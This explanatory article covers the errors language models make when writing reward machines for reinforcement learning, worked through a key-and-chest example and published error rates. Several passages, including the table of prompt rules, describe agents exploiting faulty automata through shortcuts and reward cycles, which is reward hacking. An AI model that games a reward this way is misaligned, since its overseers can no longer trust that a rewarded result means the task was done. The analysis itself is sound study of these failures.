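# Error patterns in finite-state task automata written by language models

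## What is a task automaton, and how does it reward a learning agent?

A task automaton is a small finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task and determines when the agent has earned a reward. Task automata are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries out actions in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and tries to learn the behaviour that earns the most. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* that artificial agents do not perceive reward by nature, so someone has to program the reward function, even for an agent that acts in the real world. When a task has several stages, the reward function has to keep a record of what the agent has already done, and an automaton is a compact way to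 do this.

Engineers used to write these machines by hand. Researchers now also ask language models to write them from a plain-language instruction, and the models make recurring errors. They omit stages or merge them, require an order that the instruction left free, or leave out any way to record that the agent has failed. Sometimes no path leads to the finished state, two transitions apply at once, or no transition applies where one should. The effect of each error on an agent follows from how a correct machine gives rewards.

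### A small task and its machine

Take the instruction "collect the red key and the blue key in either order, then open the chest, and never step on lava". The agent moves through a room one square per step. Reaching a key picks it up, and reaching the chest opens it. The chest has no lock, and its lid falls shut when the agent walks away, so the agent can open it at any time and as often as it likes, keys or no keys. Nothing in the room enforces the keys; only the automaton does. The distances, in steps along the shortest paths around the lava, are:

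| From | to red key | to blue key | to chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| red key | – | 8 | 6 |
| blue key | 8 | – | 12 |

An *event* is a named true-or-false condition about the environment. This task uses four: `got_red` (the agent has just picked up the red key), `got_blue`, `opened_chest` and `on_lava`. A *label* is the set of events true at one time step, and a *trace* is the sequence of labels from one episode (one attempt at the task). Four events allow 2⁴ = 16 labels, but the keys, the chest and the lava lie on different squares, so only five occur: the empty label, which most steps have, and the four that contain a single event.

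The *labelling function* is the code or model that decides which events are true at each step. In a simulator, it can be a few lines of code that read the simulator's internal state. Labelling is harder without that access. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) give images of the scene to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, and ask it which events are true. A wrong label can put a correct automaton in the wrong state, which is an error in the labelling rather than the automaton. In the key-and-chest task, every label is correct.

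Events also differ in how long they stay true. A *momentary event* is true only at the step when it happens, while a *lasting event* stays true until something changes it. Parac and Ardon use both. In one of their environments, the agent picks up balls and boxes, which then vanish from the room, so "a red object was just picked up" is true for one step and the agent can't undo the pickup. In another, a robot arm opens a drawer, and "the drawer is open" stays true until the arm closes it. The key pickups, like those of the balls and boxes, are momentary and can't be undone.

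The automaton consists of *states*, which stand for stages of the task, and *transitions* between them. Each transition has a *guard*, a condition on events under which it fires. A guard can be a single event or a formula such as "`got_red` and not `on_lava`". A label containing only `got_red` satisfies that formula, but a label containing both events does not. An *absorbing state* is one that no transition leaves. Two examples are the *accepting state*, which means that the task is done, and the *failure state*, which means that the agent can no longer do it correctly.

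The correct machine for the key-and-chest task has six states. In its transition table, each row is the current state, each column is the label that arrives, and each cell is the next state. Only one of these transitions gives a reward.

| State | empty label | `got_red` | `got_blue` | `opened_chest` | `on_lava` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key (start) | no key | red | blue | no key | failed |
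| red | red | red | both | red | failed |
| blue | blue | both | blue | blue | failed |
| both | both | both | both | **done, pays 1** | failed |
| done | done | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Some cells in the table cover cases that can never occur. The room holds one red key, so `got_red` cannot occur when the machine is already in "red" or "both". The agent can open the chest before it has the keys, but this changes nothing in the table because the instruction does not forbid it. A stricter reading might send the machine to "failed" instead, which would make it a different task with the same best route.

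The table has no *backward transitions*, which return the machine to an earlier stage when the agent undoes its progress. It doesn't need any because the agent cannot lose a key. If the agent could drop one, the correct machine would have to go from "both" back to "red" or "blue", which would create a loop. A loop is harmless if none of its transitions gives a reward. But if the rewards around a loop of automaton states add up to more than zero, the loop is a *reward cycle*, and an agent can repeat it to collect reward without finishing the task.

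### The machine as a tuple

A task automaton whose transitions also pay rewards to a learning agent is a *reward machine*. The 2018 paper that introduced the idea defines it as a tuple

$$\langle U, u_0, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$$

over a set of events $P$. Here $U$ is a finite set of states and $u_0$ is the one in which the machine starts. The state-transition function $\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U$ takes a state and a label and returns the next state ($2^P$ is mathematical shorthand for the set of all possible labels). The function $\delta_r$ sets the reward, and in this version it depends on the pair of states that the machine moves between. No state is terminal. The running example in that paper is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking the decorations on the way, and a broken decoration sends the machine to a state from which it can earn nothing more.

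*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) revises the definition to $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$, where $F$ is a set of terminal states that end the episode. In general, $\delta_r$ returns a reward function over environment steps, but the paper also defines a *simple* reward machine, where $\delta_r : U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$ returns one number for each state and label. The key-and-chest machine is a simple reward machine. Its $U$ is {no key, red, blue, both}, its $F$ is {done, failed}, $\delta_u$ is given by the table, and $\delta_r$ is 1 for the state "both" with the label `opened_chest` and 0 otherwise.

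The set $F$ lumps success and failure together, and only the reward on the way in tells them apart. More recent definitions separate them. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the machine one accepting state $u_A$ and one rejecting state $u_R$, their name for the failure state, and sort traces to match. A goal trace should end in $u_A$, a dead-end trace in $u_R$, and an incomplete trace in neither. With most of the empty labels cut out, a goal trace of the key-and-chest task is

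∅, {`got_blue`}, ∅, {`got_red`}, {`opened_chest`}

and it takes the machine through no key, no key, blue, blue, both, done. Replace the last label with {`on_lava`} and the trace is a dead end. Cut the last label off and it is incomplete.

If you remove the rewards from a task automaton and keep its accepting states, you get a deterministic finite automaton, which computer scientists have studied for decades. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues start with a task written in a formal language, convert it into a finite automaton with standard tools, and then add rewards. One of their tasks, collecting wood and iron in any order and then using the factory, has nearly the same structure as the keys and the chest. Because a task automaton has finitely many states, it cannot base a reward on how many times the agent has visited a place when that number has no upper limit.

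### Learning over the product

Suppose the agent sees its position in the room but not what it has collected. When it stands in front of the chest, its view is the same whether it has two keys or none, but opening the chest should give a reward of 1 with two keys and 0 with none. A reward function that depends only on the current view can't distinguish these cases. The reward depends on history, so it is called non-Markovian.

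The remedy is to let the agent also see the automaton state, which records the relevant history. The agent then learns over pairs $(s, u)$ of an environment state and an automaton state, and the space of these pairs is called the *product*. "At the chest, no key" and "at the chest, both" are now different situations, so the agent can learn different behaviour for each.

A single step runs as follows. The agent is in $(s, u)$ and takes action $a$. The environment moves to $s'$. The labelling function $L$ returns the label for that step, the machine moves to $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s'))$, and the agent receives the reward $r$. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, the agent keeps an estimate $q(s, u, a)$ of the total future reward from taking $a$ in $(s, u)$, and after each step it shifts that estimate towards

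$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a').$$

If $u'$ is terminal, the target is just $r$. The number $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, by which a reward loses value for every step of delay. Here it is 0.99, so a reward of 1 after $n$ steps is worth $0.99^n$. (The formula as it stands leaves the reward of the very first step undiscounted, which would divide every figure below by 0.99 and change no comparison.)

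Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy, a rule for choosing actions, earns the same expected return in the product as in the environment with the machine attached. Because the product is an ordinary decision problem, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies to it. An algorithm that converges to optimal policies on ordinary problems also converges to an optimal policy here. Q-learning, for example, does so when it can store a separate estimate for every case and tries each one often enough.

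For the key-and-chest task, finding that policy by hand is a matter of adding up distances:

| Route | Steps | What the correct machine pays, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| blue, red, chest | 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 | 0.99¹⁸ = 0.835 |
| red, blue, chest | 10 + 8 + 12 = 30 | 0.99³⁰ = 0.740 |
| straight to the chest | 9 | 0 |

The best route is blue, red, chest, which takes 18 steps and has a value of 0.835. The machine allows blue and red in either order, but the room's layout makes this order shorter.

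The agent learns the values of situations backwards from the end of the task. Every estimate starts at zero, and the only step that ever gives a reward is opening the chest from "both". Once the agent has done this by chance, value spreads to earlier situations. Standing on the red key's square with the machine in "both" reaches a value of 0.99⁶ = 0.941, standing on the blue key's square with the machine in "blue" reaches 0.99¹⁴ = 0.869, and the start reaches 0.835. Lava carries no penalty in this table. The agent learns to avoid it because every situation with the machine in "failed" has a value of zero, so stepping on lava would lose the value of its current situation.

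The agent never reads the sentence about keys and lava, and the convergence guarantee concerns only $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$, so the agent learns to optimise the table. With a correct table, this is the same as following the instruction, but one wrong cell can change that. Walking straight to the chest takes 9 steps and would be worth 0.99⁹ = 0.914 if it were rewarded, which is more than the best legitimate route is worth. Only the cell for "no key" and `opened_chest` prevents that reward. If the table allows such a route, an agent that learns well will find it, and a better learner will find it more reliably.

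### What a language model receives and returns

Parac and Ardon prompt a language model for such a machine in two calls. In the first, the model reads all the task descriptions for an environment and lists the events they need, each with a short symbol and a description. In the second, it receives a single task, the event list, a description of the scene, and physical constraints, such as that the agent picks up at most one object at a time. It must return the machine as a list of transitions, one per line, each with a from-state, a to-state, a guard and a reward. The initial state is always `u0`, the accepting state `uA` and the rejecting state `uR`. The reward is 1 for reaching `uA`, 0 for intermediate transitions, and −1 for a backward transition out of `uA`.

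In that format the whole key-and-chest machine takes nine lines:

```
(u0, u1, got_red, 0)
(u0, u2, got_blue, 0)
(u1, u3, got_blue, 0)
(u2, u3, got_red, 0)
(u3, uA, opened_chest, 1)
(u0, uR, on_lava, 0)
(u1, uR, on_lava, 0)
(u2, uR, on_lava, 0)
(u3, uR, on_lava, 0)
```

The four nonterminal states have 20 cells in the table, five for each state, and nine of them appear here. In the other 11, the machine stays in the same state, and the prompt's instructions are to omit such self-loops when they give no reward. This keeps the answer short, but it makes a transition the model forgot indistinguishable from a self-loop it intended.

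Much of the rest of the prompt consists of warnings. Guards out of the same state must exclude one another. The model must not add shortcuts that skip intermediate states. If the agent can reverse a lasting condition, the machine needs backward transitions from every state where that condition was established, but it should have no backward transitions for momentary events. The prompt presumably includes these rules because language models broke them in earlier attempts.

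In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the automaton, the Python code for the labelling function and a plain-language description of each state. A second model, or sometimes a human, critiques this work over several rounds. The method also adds the automaton's reward to the environment's own, whereas in the key-and-chest task the agent receives only the automaton's reward.

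### When two machines count as the same

To check a generated machine against a correct one, comparing them line by line is no use, because state names are arbitrary. What matters is which traces they accept. Two automata are *trace-equivalent* if they accept the same traces, whatever their states are called. For the simpler task "pick up the red key, then open the chest":

```
A:  start --got_red--> has_key --opened_chest--> finished
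B:  q0    --got_red--> q1      --opened_chest--> q2
```

A and B are trace-equivalent because both accept exactly those traces in which `got_red` occurs and `opened_chest` occurs at some later step. A machine that went from its start state to its accepting state on `opened_chest` alone would not be equivalent to them, because it would accept the one-step trace {`opened_chest`}, which A and B reject.

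Machines with different numbers of states can also be interchangeable. Splitting "both" into "both, red last" and "both, blue last" gives a seven-state machine that accepts the same traces as the six-state table. One could also merge "red" and "blue" into a single "one key" state that moves on to "both" at the next pickup of either key. The merged machine is not strictly equivalent to the six-state table, because it also accepts {`got_red`}, {`got_red`}, {`opened_chest`}. But the room has only one red key, so this trace can never occur, and the merged machine and the table are interchangeable for an agent in this room.

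In practice, researchers check a finite sample of traces. Parac and Ardon count two machines as equivalent if they have the same minimal accepting label sequences up to length 15. For a task that repeats forever and so has no accepting state, they compare the sequences that complete one cycle. This comparison tests acceptance but not rewards. A machine that gave an extra 0.1 for each key would accept the same traces as the six-state table but give the agent different rewards.

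## How often do language models get task automata wrong?

Error rates depend on what the model has to write and how researchers check it. Of the studies discussed here, only Parac and Ardon compared generated task automata with expert-written ones trace by trace. Their language model got 0%, 5% or 28% of the automata wrong, depending on whether it wrote one automaton for the whole task or a small one for each part, and whether it had to name the events itself. Researchers who study state machines outside reinforcement learning have measured error rates above 80% in some tests, but with different inputs and metrics.

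### One machine for the whole task, or several small ones

Parac and Ardon used 12 tasks from three simulated environments: MiniWorld-Pickup, the room with the balls and boxes; OGBench-Scene, where the robot arm handles a window, two lock buttons and a cube as well as the drawer; and GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid on which the agent visits coloured circles and triangles. Google's Gemma-4-31B wrote each machine ten times, with random sampling so that the answers could differ.

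The experiment compared two prompts. One asks the model to write a single machine for the whole task. The other asks it to find independent sub-goals and write a separate machine for each. A program then runs these smaller machines in parallel as one combined machine, which accepts once all of them have accepted.

One could split the key-and-chest task into "red key, then chest" and "blue key, then chest", with a transition to failure on `on_lava` in both. The combined machine is correct because it accepts only when the agent opens the chest after picking up both keys. Whichever key the agent picks up last, the machine for that key still requires it to open the chest afterward. The program produces the state "both", so the model never has to write it out.

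For these two prompts, the model received the expert's list of events. Parac and Ardon also ran the split prompt with events that the model named. The table shows how many runs out of ten matched the expert's machine.

| Environment | Task | One machine | Separate machines | Separate machines, own events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | Red, green, then blue triangle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GeoGrid | The same, repeated forever | 10 | 10 | 10 |
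| GeoGrid | All six objects, reds before blues before greens | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GeoGrid | Red, blue, then green object, no triangles | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OGBench-Scene | Open the drawer and the window | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| OGBench-Scene | Close the drawer and window, then lock both | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| OGBench-Scene | Put the cube in the drawer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OGBench-Scene | Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0 | 10 | 10 |
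| MiniWorld-Pickup | Red, green, then blue box | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | All six objects, reds before blues before greens | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | Red, blue, then green ball, no boxes | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | A ball, a box, then another ball | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **87 of 120** | **120 of 120** | **114 of 120** |

The 28% error rate for single machines averages over two very different groups of tasks. The model failed every time on three robot-arm tasks, because these tasks leave the order free and one machine has to cover every interleaving. On the other nine tasks, it was right in 87 of 90 runs. The average is therefore a poor guide to what to expect on a new task.

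A perfect score in a single row of the table doesn't rule out a fairly high failure rate, because a model that fails 26% of the time still gets ten out of ten about once in twenty attempts. All 120 runs together lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 2.5%, but only for these 12 tasks and these prompts. Repeating each task ten times shows how consistent the model is but doesn't add to the variety of tasks.

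By a standard result in automata theory, if two deterministic machines with $n$ and $m$ states accept different traces, then there is a trace of at most $n + m - 2$ labels that only one of them accepts. For two six-state machines the limit is 10 labels, so checking all traces up to length 15 is as good as a proof for a task the size of the key-and-chest example. For two ten-state machines the limit is 18, so the same check is only strong evidence that they are equivalent.

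Comparing machines with different events took an extra step. In GeoGrid, for example, Gemma named six separate objects where the expert had used three colours and two shapes. Gemma then wrote each of its events as a formula over the expert's events, and a program used those formulas to translate the expert's traces. In every run, the generated events could express everything the tasks required. All six failures were malformed machines, such as ones with two transitions that applied at once. A program can detect such an overlap without knowing anything about the task, so a user could reject the answer and ask again.

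Two machines that accept the same traces can still give different rewards, and this matters more when a task is split. If the program simply added up the rewards of the two small key-and-chest machines, the agent would earn 1 for the red key and the chest, and another 1 for the blue key and the chest. Going blue, red, chest would then be worth 2 × 0.835 = 1.67, and going blue, chest, red, chest would be worth 0.851 + 0.755 = 1.61. The intended route is still worth more in this room, but not by much.

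Parac and Ardon trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so their learning results don't show how much the 33 wrong single machines would have hurt an agent's learning.

### A second model as critic and judge

In ARM-FM, Creus Castanver and colleagues have one model, the generator, write the machine and a second, the critic, review it. The critic checks whether the machine uses as few states as possible, covers edge cases, rewards progress and penalises setbacks, and enforces the mission through its sequence of states. It then either approves the machine or lists fixes for the generator to make in another attempt. Another generator and critic do the same for the Python functions that detect events. When a person replaces the critic, the generator receives the person's comment together with all earlier attempts and feedback.

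The paper lists human interventions in seven rows, each covering one environment or group of environments. People intervened in three rows, adding a transition for a dropped key in one, asking for more intermediate rewards in another, and rescaling the reward values in the third. For the DoorKey tasks, in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, three rounds between the two models were enough, and a human check found the result correct. One of the four rows without intervention covers the 1,000 tasks described below, where a judge model did the checking. Excluding that row, people intervened in three of six.

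This measure is rough because a row can stand for one task or a whole family of tasks, and a person who asks for denser rewards may be improving a machine that was already correct. The critic also seems to miss small errors. The printed machine for Craftium, a Minecraft-like game, lists the states `u0` to `u3`, but its last transition leads to `u4`. A few lines of code would catch this error, though it may exist only in the printed version.

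Creus Castanver and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,000 tasks sampled from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that combines goals and rules at random. In one task, the agent must place a blue pyramid near a purple square, which turns them into a red circle, and then bring the circle to a green goal. A yellow circle in the same room can make the task impossible. Open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote the machines, the code that detects events and a description of each state, and another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, scored the results. Larger models such as Qwen3-32B got complete specifications right considerably more often than smaller ones, and Mistral-Small was better at the structure of the machine than at the code.

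The trend with model size is plausible, but the scores come from a language model that can itself make mistakes. For example, suppose a key-and-chest machine has an extra transition from "red" to "done" on `opened_chest`. Each line looks reasonable, and a judge has to follow the right path through the machine to notice that the blue key is optional. A program that runs this machine alongside a correct one finds the error at the second label, with the trace {`got_red`}, {`opened_chest`}. The judge is also a Qwen model, like one of the best performers. It wrote none of the machines it scored, but models from one family may still misread the same task in the same way.

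Successful training is also evidence that a machine is correct, but it is fairly weak evidence because the agent may never meet a wrong transition. Creus Castanver and colleagues trained an agent on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once, and it kept performing well. This shows only that the machines were good enough to learn from.

### Copying a machine from a full description

Software engineers have measured language models' errors in writing state machines in more detail. In *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026) asked GPT-4o to write machines from English requirements. Each transition of these machines produces an output, much as a reward machine's transition gives a reward. One program created random machines with five inputs and two outputs, and another described each machine in English, one sentence per transition.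 GPT-4o had to turn the sentences into a table, which the researchers compared with the original machine.

In one experiment, GPT-4o got 2 of 30 five-state machines and 9 of 30 ten-state machines wrong. The researchers sort the faults into four types. The counts below are for the ten-state machines and were calculated from the published averages.

| Fault | Count | What it would look like in the key-and-chest table |
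|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | 13 | The cell for "red" and `got_blue` is empty |
| Wrong next state | 10 | "red" and `got_blue` lead back to "no key" |
| Wrong output | 8 | "both" and `opened_chest` pay 0 |
| Extra transition, usually a second one for the same input | 2 | "red" and `got_blue` lead to "both" and also to "done" |
| **Total** | **33** | |

The paper describes missing transitions and wrong outputs as the most common faults, but by its own averages wrong next states came second. The 30 machines, each with ten states and five inputs, had 1,500 transitions in total, and about 2.2% of these were faulty. If the faults had occurred independently, about 20 of the machines would have had at least one. Only 9 did, and the worst had 11. The model apparently copied most machines without error and lost track of its position in a few.

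Error rates varied widely between experiments. Two more experiments with five-state machines gave 1 and 5 wrong out of 30, and another with ten-state machines gave 7. With a new prompt, the errors rose to 15 of 30 for five states and 26 of 30 for ten. Different random machines may explain part of the increase, but a jump from about 30% to 87% suggests that the wording of a prompt matters as much as the size of the machine. Nguena Timo and colleagues also found that GPT-4o got a 25-state machine right, but they tested only one machine of that size, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

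This study measures something close to transcription. A description of the key-and-chest machine in this style would need 30 sentences, one for each cell of its table, such as "in state red, when `got_blue` occurs, the machine moves to both". The instruction itself has 20 words and mentions no states, so a model that starts from it also has to invent the states. On the other hand, the random machines don't represent anything, so the model can't use common sense to notice a mistake. The authors expect descriptions of real systems to be easier for that reason.

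They then asked GPT-4o to repair its wrong machines, a test relevant to loops like the one in ARM-FM. When they listed the exact transitions to add and remove, the model fixed all 9 faulty ten-state machines, 7 of them at the first attempt. When they gave it an input sequence and the output that the machine should have produced, it fixed none of the 7 faulty ten-state machines in that experiment. In the key-and-chest task, the first kind of correction would be "the machine must not move from red to done", and the second would be "the machine should not accept after the red key and the chest". The model had trouble working back from wrong behaviour to the transition that caused it.

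### Inventing the states

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) had the model devise the states itself. Each problem defines a set of strings, either in words or as a regular expression (a compact formula for such a set). The model must write a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly those strings, with letters as its inputs instead of labels.

They collected 90 problems from textbooks and university problem sets, and made 180 new ones, of which they wrote 60 by hand and derived 120 from random automata. All three models answered every one of 50 factual questions about automata correctly. Building the automata was much harder for them:

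| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public problems, direct answer | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New problems, direct answer | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New problems, step-by-step reasoning | 16.7% | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| New problems, several construction methods | 24.1% | no score (time-outs) | 54.0% |

Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models succeed on familiar problems mainly through memorisation. In their best example, all three models built a correct automaton for "the third-to-last letter is a", but failed on a similar language where the fourth-to-last letter had to be a and the string could not contain "bb" before an a. Gemini's automaton accepted "aaa", which has no fourth-to-last letter.

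The overall gap is less clear-cut because the new problems are also harder. The study rates 74 of the 180 problems as hard, which for the derived problems means an automaton with at least 13 states. Many of the public problems are as simple as "ends with ab". The drop therefore combines the effects of unfamiliarity and size, and the study doesn't separate the two. The percentages also don't match the stated numbers of problems, since 84.2% of 90 is 75.8, so the scores must be based on some other count. The study's claim that errors persist whatever the prompt is too strong for Gemini, which improved by almost 25 points when it tried several construction methods.

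More useful for task automata is their catalogue of what went wrong, drawn from over 500 incorrect answers. Several of the errors have direct counterparts in the key-and-chest task:

- **Oversimplified reading.** One formula describes all strings of at least two letters that end in a. A model read it as "ends with a" and dropped the requirement that something must come before. A task automaton with this error might reward opening the chest without the keys.
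- **A construction that contradicts the stated reading.** A model correctly described a language as "ends with ab" and then built an automaton for "ends with ba". In a task, this would reverse two steps.
- **Constraints lost in combination.** Models handled each part of a formula correctly but made mistakes once they joined the parts together.
- **Accepting too much.** Models often tested their automata on strings that should pass and ignored strings that should fail. For a learning agent this is an expensive error, since a wrongly accepted trace can be a shortcut, like the walk straight to the chest.
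- **Superfluous states.** Models added states that no input reaches, or that duplicate others. On their own, these don't change which strings the automaton accepts.

Two reviewers checked every automaton and required its states to have a sensible meaning, so an answer could fail even though it accepted the right strings. The automatic check tested all strings of up to six letters and 2,000 random strings of 7 to 15 letters. Two different automata with 13 states each can agree on every string shorter than 24 letters, so some wrong answers may have passed, as the authors acknowledge.

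The models also received hints on the problems they had got wrong. The first hint was a set of strings that the automaton handled incorrectly. If that didn't help, the next hint identified the faulty part of the model's reasoning, and the last gave the exact error. By the end, the models had solved all the easy problems, but GPT-5.1 still failed on 54% of the hard ones, Gemini on 45% and Grok on 39%. The key-and-chest machine would count as medium by its number of states, and between 20% and 38% of medium problems remained unsolved. These results roughly agree with the repair results for GPT-4o, though GPT-5.1, Gemini and Grok often failed even after a hint that named the exact error. Failed traces are useful for finding out that a machine is wrong, but giving them to a language model as feedback is apparently a much less reliable way to get the machine fixed.

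### From a correct machine to working code

An automaton also needs code to run it and to detect its events. In *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this step on software for devices such as cars and industrial controllers. Only 80 of the benchmark's 5,142 samples concern state machines. The models had to turn written requirements into a state diagram in PlantUML (a text notation for diagrams), turn such a diagram into code, and write code directly from the requirements.

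The six models did reasonably well at writing state machines but had clear problems turning them into code. Mistral-Small showed the same pattern in the ARM-FM test. For a learning agent, a correct machine with faulty code may be no better than a faulty machine. If the function for `opened_chest` returned true whenever the agent stood next to the chest, the agent would earn the reward without opening it, even though every cell in the key-and-chest table was correct.

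Huang and colleagues used requirements that describe a device's behaviour, so their results may not apply to one-sentence instructions. But the results suggest that comparing machines trace by trace, as Parac and Ardon did, leaves out a step where models are weaker.

### What the warnings in the prompts suggest

The rules in a prompt are indirect evidence of what goes wrong if they were written in response to errors. Some may only be precautions, and the rules don't show how frequent the errors were. Besides the rules on overlapping guards, shortcuts and backward transitions, the prompts include the following.

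| Rule | Prompt | The error in the key-and-chest task |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two consecutive transitions that have the same guard | Parac and Ardon | The agent has to open the chest twice, which takes 20 steps instead of 18 and lowers the value from 0.835 to 0.818 |
| Let the last required event lead straight to the accepting state | Parac and Ardon | After the chest opening, the machine waits in an extra state for an event that may never come |
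| Use guards that pick out a single object | Parac and Ardon | A guard "picked up a key" fires for either key, so the machine can't tell which one is missing |
| In repeating tasks, add no failure state unless the task names something to avoid | Parac and Ardon | Opening the chest too early counts as failure, although the instruction allows it |
| Base events on conditions, not on the agent's actions | Creus Castanver and colleagues | The action "pick up" counts as getting a key even when no key is in reach |
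| Leave no unreachable states and no unintended loops | Creus Castanver and colleagues | No path leads to "done" |
| Choose reward sizes that prevent reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing the task | Creus Castanver and colleagues | A small reward for every chest opening pays the agent to open the lid again and again |

Parac and Ardon prompt for as many meaningful intermediate states as possible, while Creus Castanver and colleagues prompt for as few states as possible. A model that follows one team's prompt may therefore write a machine that the other team's critic would reject.

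Some rules also give the model part of the answer. For MiniWorld-Pickup tasks with a strict order, Parac and Ardon instruct the model to treat every pickup other than the next expected one as a failure. The instruction "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box" doesn't forbid picking up a ball along the way. The expert's machine presumably follows the same convention, since the generated machines matched it in every run of that task. The matches are therefore partly due to the model understanding the task and partly due to the prompt explaining how the expert reads such instructions.

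Rules in the prompt don't prevent every error either. Nguena Timo and colleagues told GPT-4o that the machine should be complete and deterministic, but the faults they counted still included 13 missing transitions and 2 extra ones. Gemma also wrote machines with overlapping transitions when the prompt explicitly ruled them out. Parac and Ardon report no run without their rules, so their counts describe a model that had received extensive instructions. None of these studies measured how often the machine would be wrong if a user typed in a single sentence about keys and a chest, without such rules.

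## What does an agent learn when stages are missing or merged?

A task automaton's only record of an episode is its current state. If it has no state for some stage of the task, or one state for two stages, it can give the same rewards in situations that should be rewarded differently, and the agent learns the easier task that the remaining states define. A small automaton isn't always defective, though, because some stages can share a state, and automata theory has an exact test for when they can.

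### When two histories need different states

A *history* is the sequence of labels that have arrived so far, and a *continuation* is a possible sequence of labels still to come. Two histories need different states if some continuation would complete the task after one of them but not after the other. Otherwise, nothing later in the episode depends on which history occurred, and one state is enough for both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that the smallest deterministic automaton for a task has exactly one state for each group of histories that no continuation distinguishes.

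The six-state key-and-chest machine has 15 pairs of states, and for each pair a separating continuation is easy to find:

| Pair | Continuation that separates them |
|---|---|
| "no key" and "red" | {`got_blue`}, {`opened_chest`} |
| "no key" and "blue" | {`got_red`}, {`opened_chest`} |
| "both" and any of "no key", "red", "blue" | {`opened_chest`} |
| "red" and "blue" | {`got_blue`}, {`opened_chest`} |
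| "failed" and any unfinished state | the steps still missing, such as {`opened_chest`} for "both" |
| "done" and any other state | the empty continuation, since the task is already complete |

A machine with five states must therefore merge two of these six histories and get at least one trace wrong, though that trace may never occur. Merging "red" and "blue" is harmless in this room, so five states are enough for the traces that can happen there. A machine with four states will make a mistake that an agent could run into.

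A reward machine must also pay the right amounts, so the test has to cover rewards. Write $\rho(z \mid x)$ for the rewards that the task should give during continuation $z$ after history $x$. Two histories $x$ and $y$ can share a state only if

$$\rho(z \mid x) = \rho(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every continuation } z.$$

Suppose that opening the chest gave a reward of 1 when the red key came last and 0.8 when the blue key came last. The accepted traces would be the same as before, but "both" would have to split into two states. Rewards alone aren't a sufficient test either. Neither "done" nor "failed" gives any further reward, so only acceptance distinguishes them.

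The number of states a task needs also depends on its events. If two lasting events, `holding_red` and `holding_blue`, replace the momentary pickups, the machine needs only three states and can detect success with a single transition whose guard is "`opened_chest` and `holding_red` and `holding_blue`". The labels now carry the history that the states used to carry. A state count therefore isn't very informative by itself. In their benchmark, Huang and colleagues score generated diagrams partly by State Coverage, the share of the reference machine's states that the generated one contains. A key-and-chest machine without "both" would cover five of six states and be badly wrong, while the harmless machine that merges "red" and "blue" into "one key" would cover four or five, depending on how the merged state is matched.

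### What the agent does with a smaller machine

The table shows an agent's best route after one change to the key-and-chest machine. All distances and the discount factor are unchanged.

| Machine | Best route | Steps | Value | Follows the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | blue, red, chest | 18 | 0.835 | yes |
| Both key stages missing | chest | 9 | 0.914 | no |
| Blue-key stage missing | red, chest | 16 | 0.851 | no |
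| Chest stage missing, so the second key completes the task | blue, red | 12 | 0.886 | no |
| "red" and "blue" merged, momentary pickups | blue, red, chest | 18 | 0.835 | yes |
| "red" and "blue" merged, lasting event "holding a key" | either key, chest | 16 | 0.851 | no |
| "both" and "done" merged | blue, red, chest, then the chest again every two steps | no end | 41.9 | only up to the first opening |

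With both key stages missing, the machine goes from "no key" to "done" on `opened_chest`, and the agent learns to walk straight to the chest. It will learn this faster than it would have learned the real task, because it has to find only one event by chance instead of three in the right order.

Dropping a requirement from a machine can only raise its best return or leave it unchanged. Every trace that completed the task before still completes it, at the same step or sooner, and some shorter traces may now complete it too. Looking for low returns therefore will not reveal a missing stage.

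Missing stages don't change which traces the machine accepts when the environment enforces those stages. If the chest were locked and opened only for an agent with both keys, `opened_chest` could not occur too early, and the three-state machine would accept exactly the right traces. But the agent, which sees only its position, would still lose its record of which keys it has.

Two experiments suggest that this loss can be considerable. Parac and Ardon had a vision-language model estimate an agent's progress on the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from images in shuffled order. The images don't show whether the agent has already visited the triangle. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers split each episode at the moment the agent reached the triangle.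 In the other experiment, Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one agent on several XLand-MiniGrid tasks with the machine's rewards but without any information about the machine's state. The agent learned something, but did worse than one that also received a description of its current stage. Both experiments removed the memory from the learner's input but kept the task correct, so they measure the effect of a missing state even when the rewards are right.

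### Merged stages and events that last

The merged "one key" machine uses the same condition, "`got_red` or `got_blue`", to move from "no key" to "one key" and from "one key" to "both". This is safe only if the pickups are momentary and can't be repeated.

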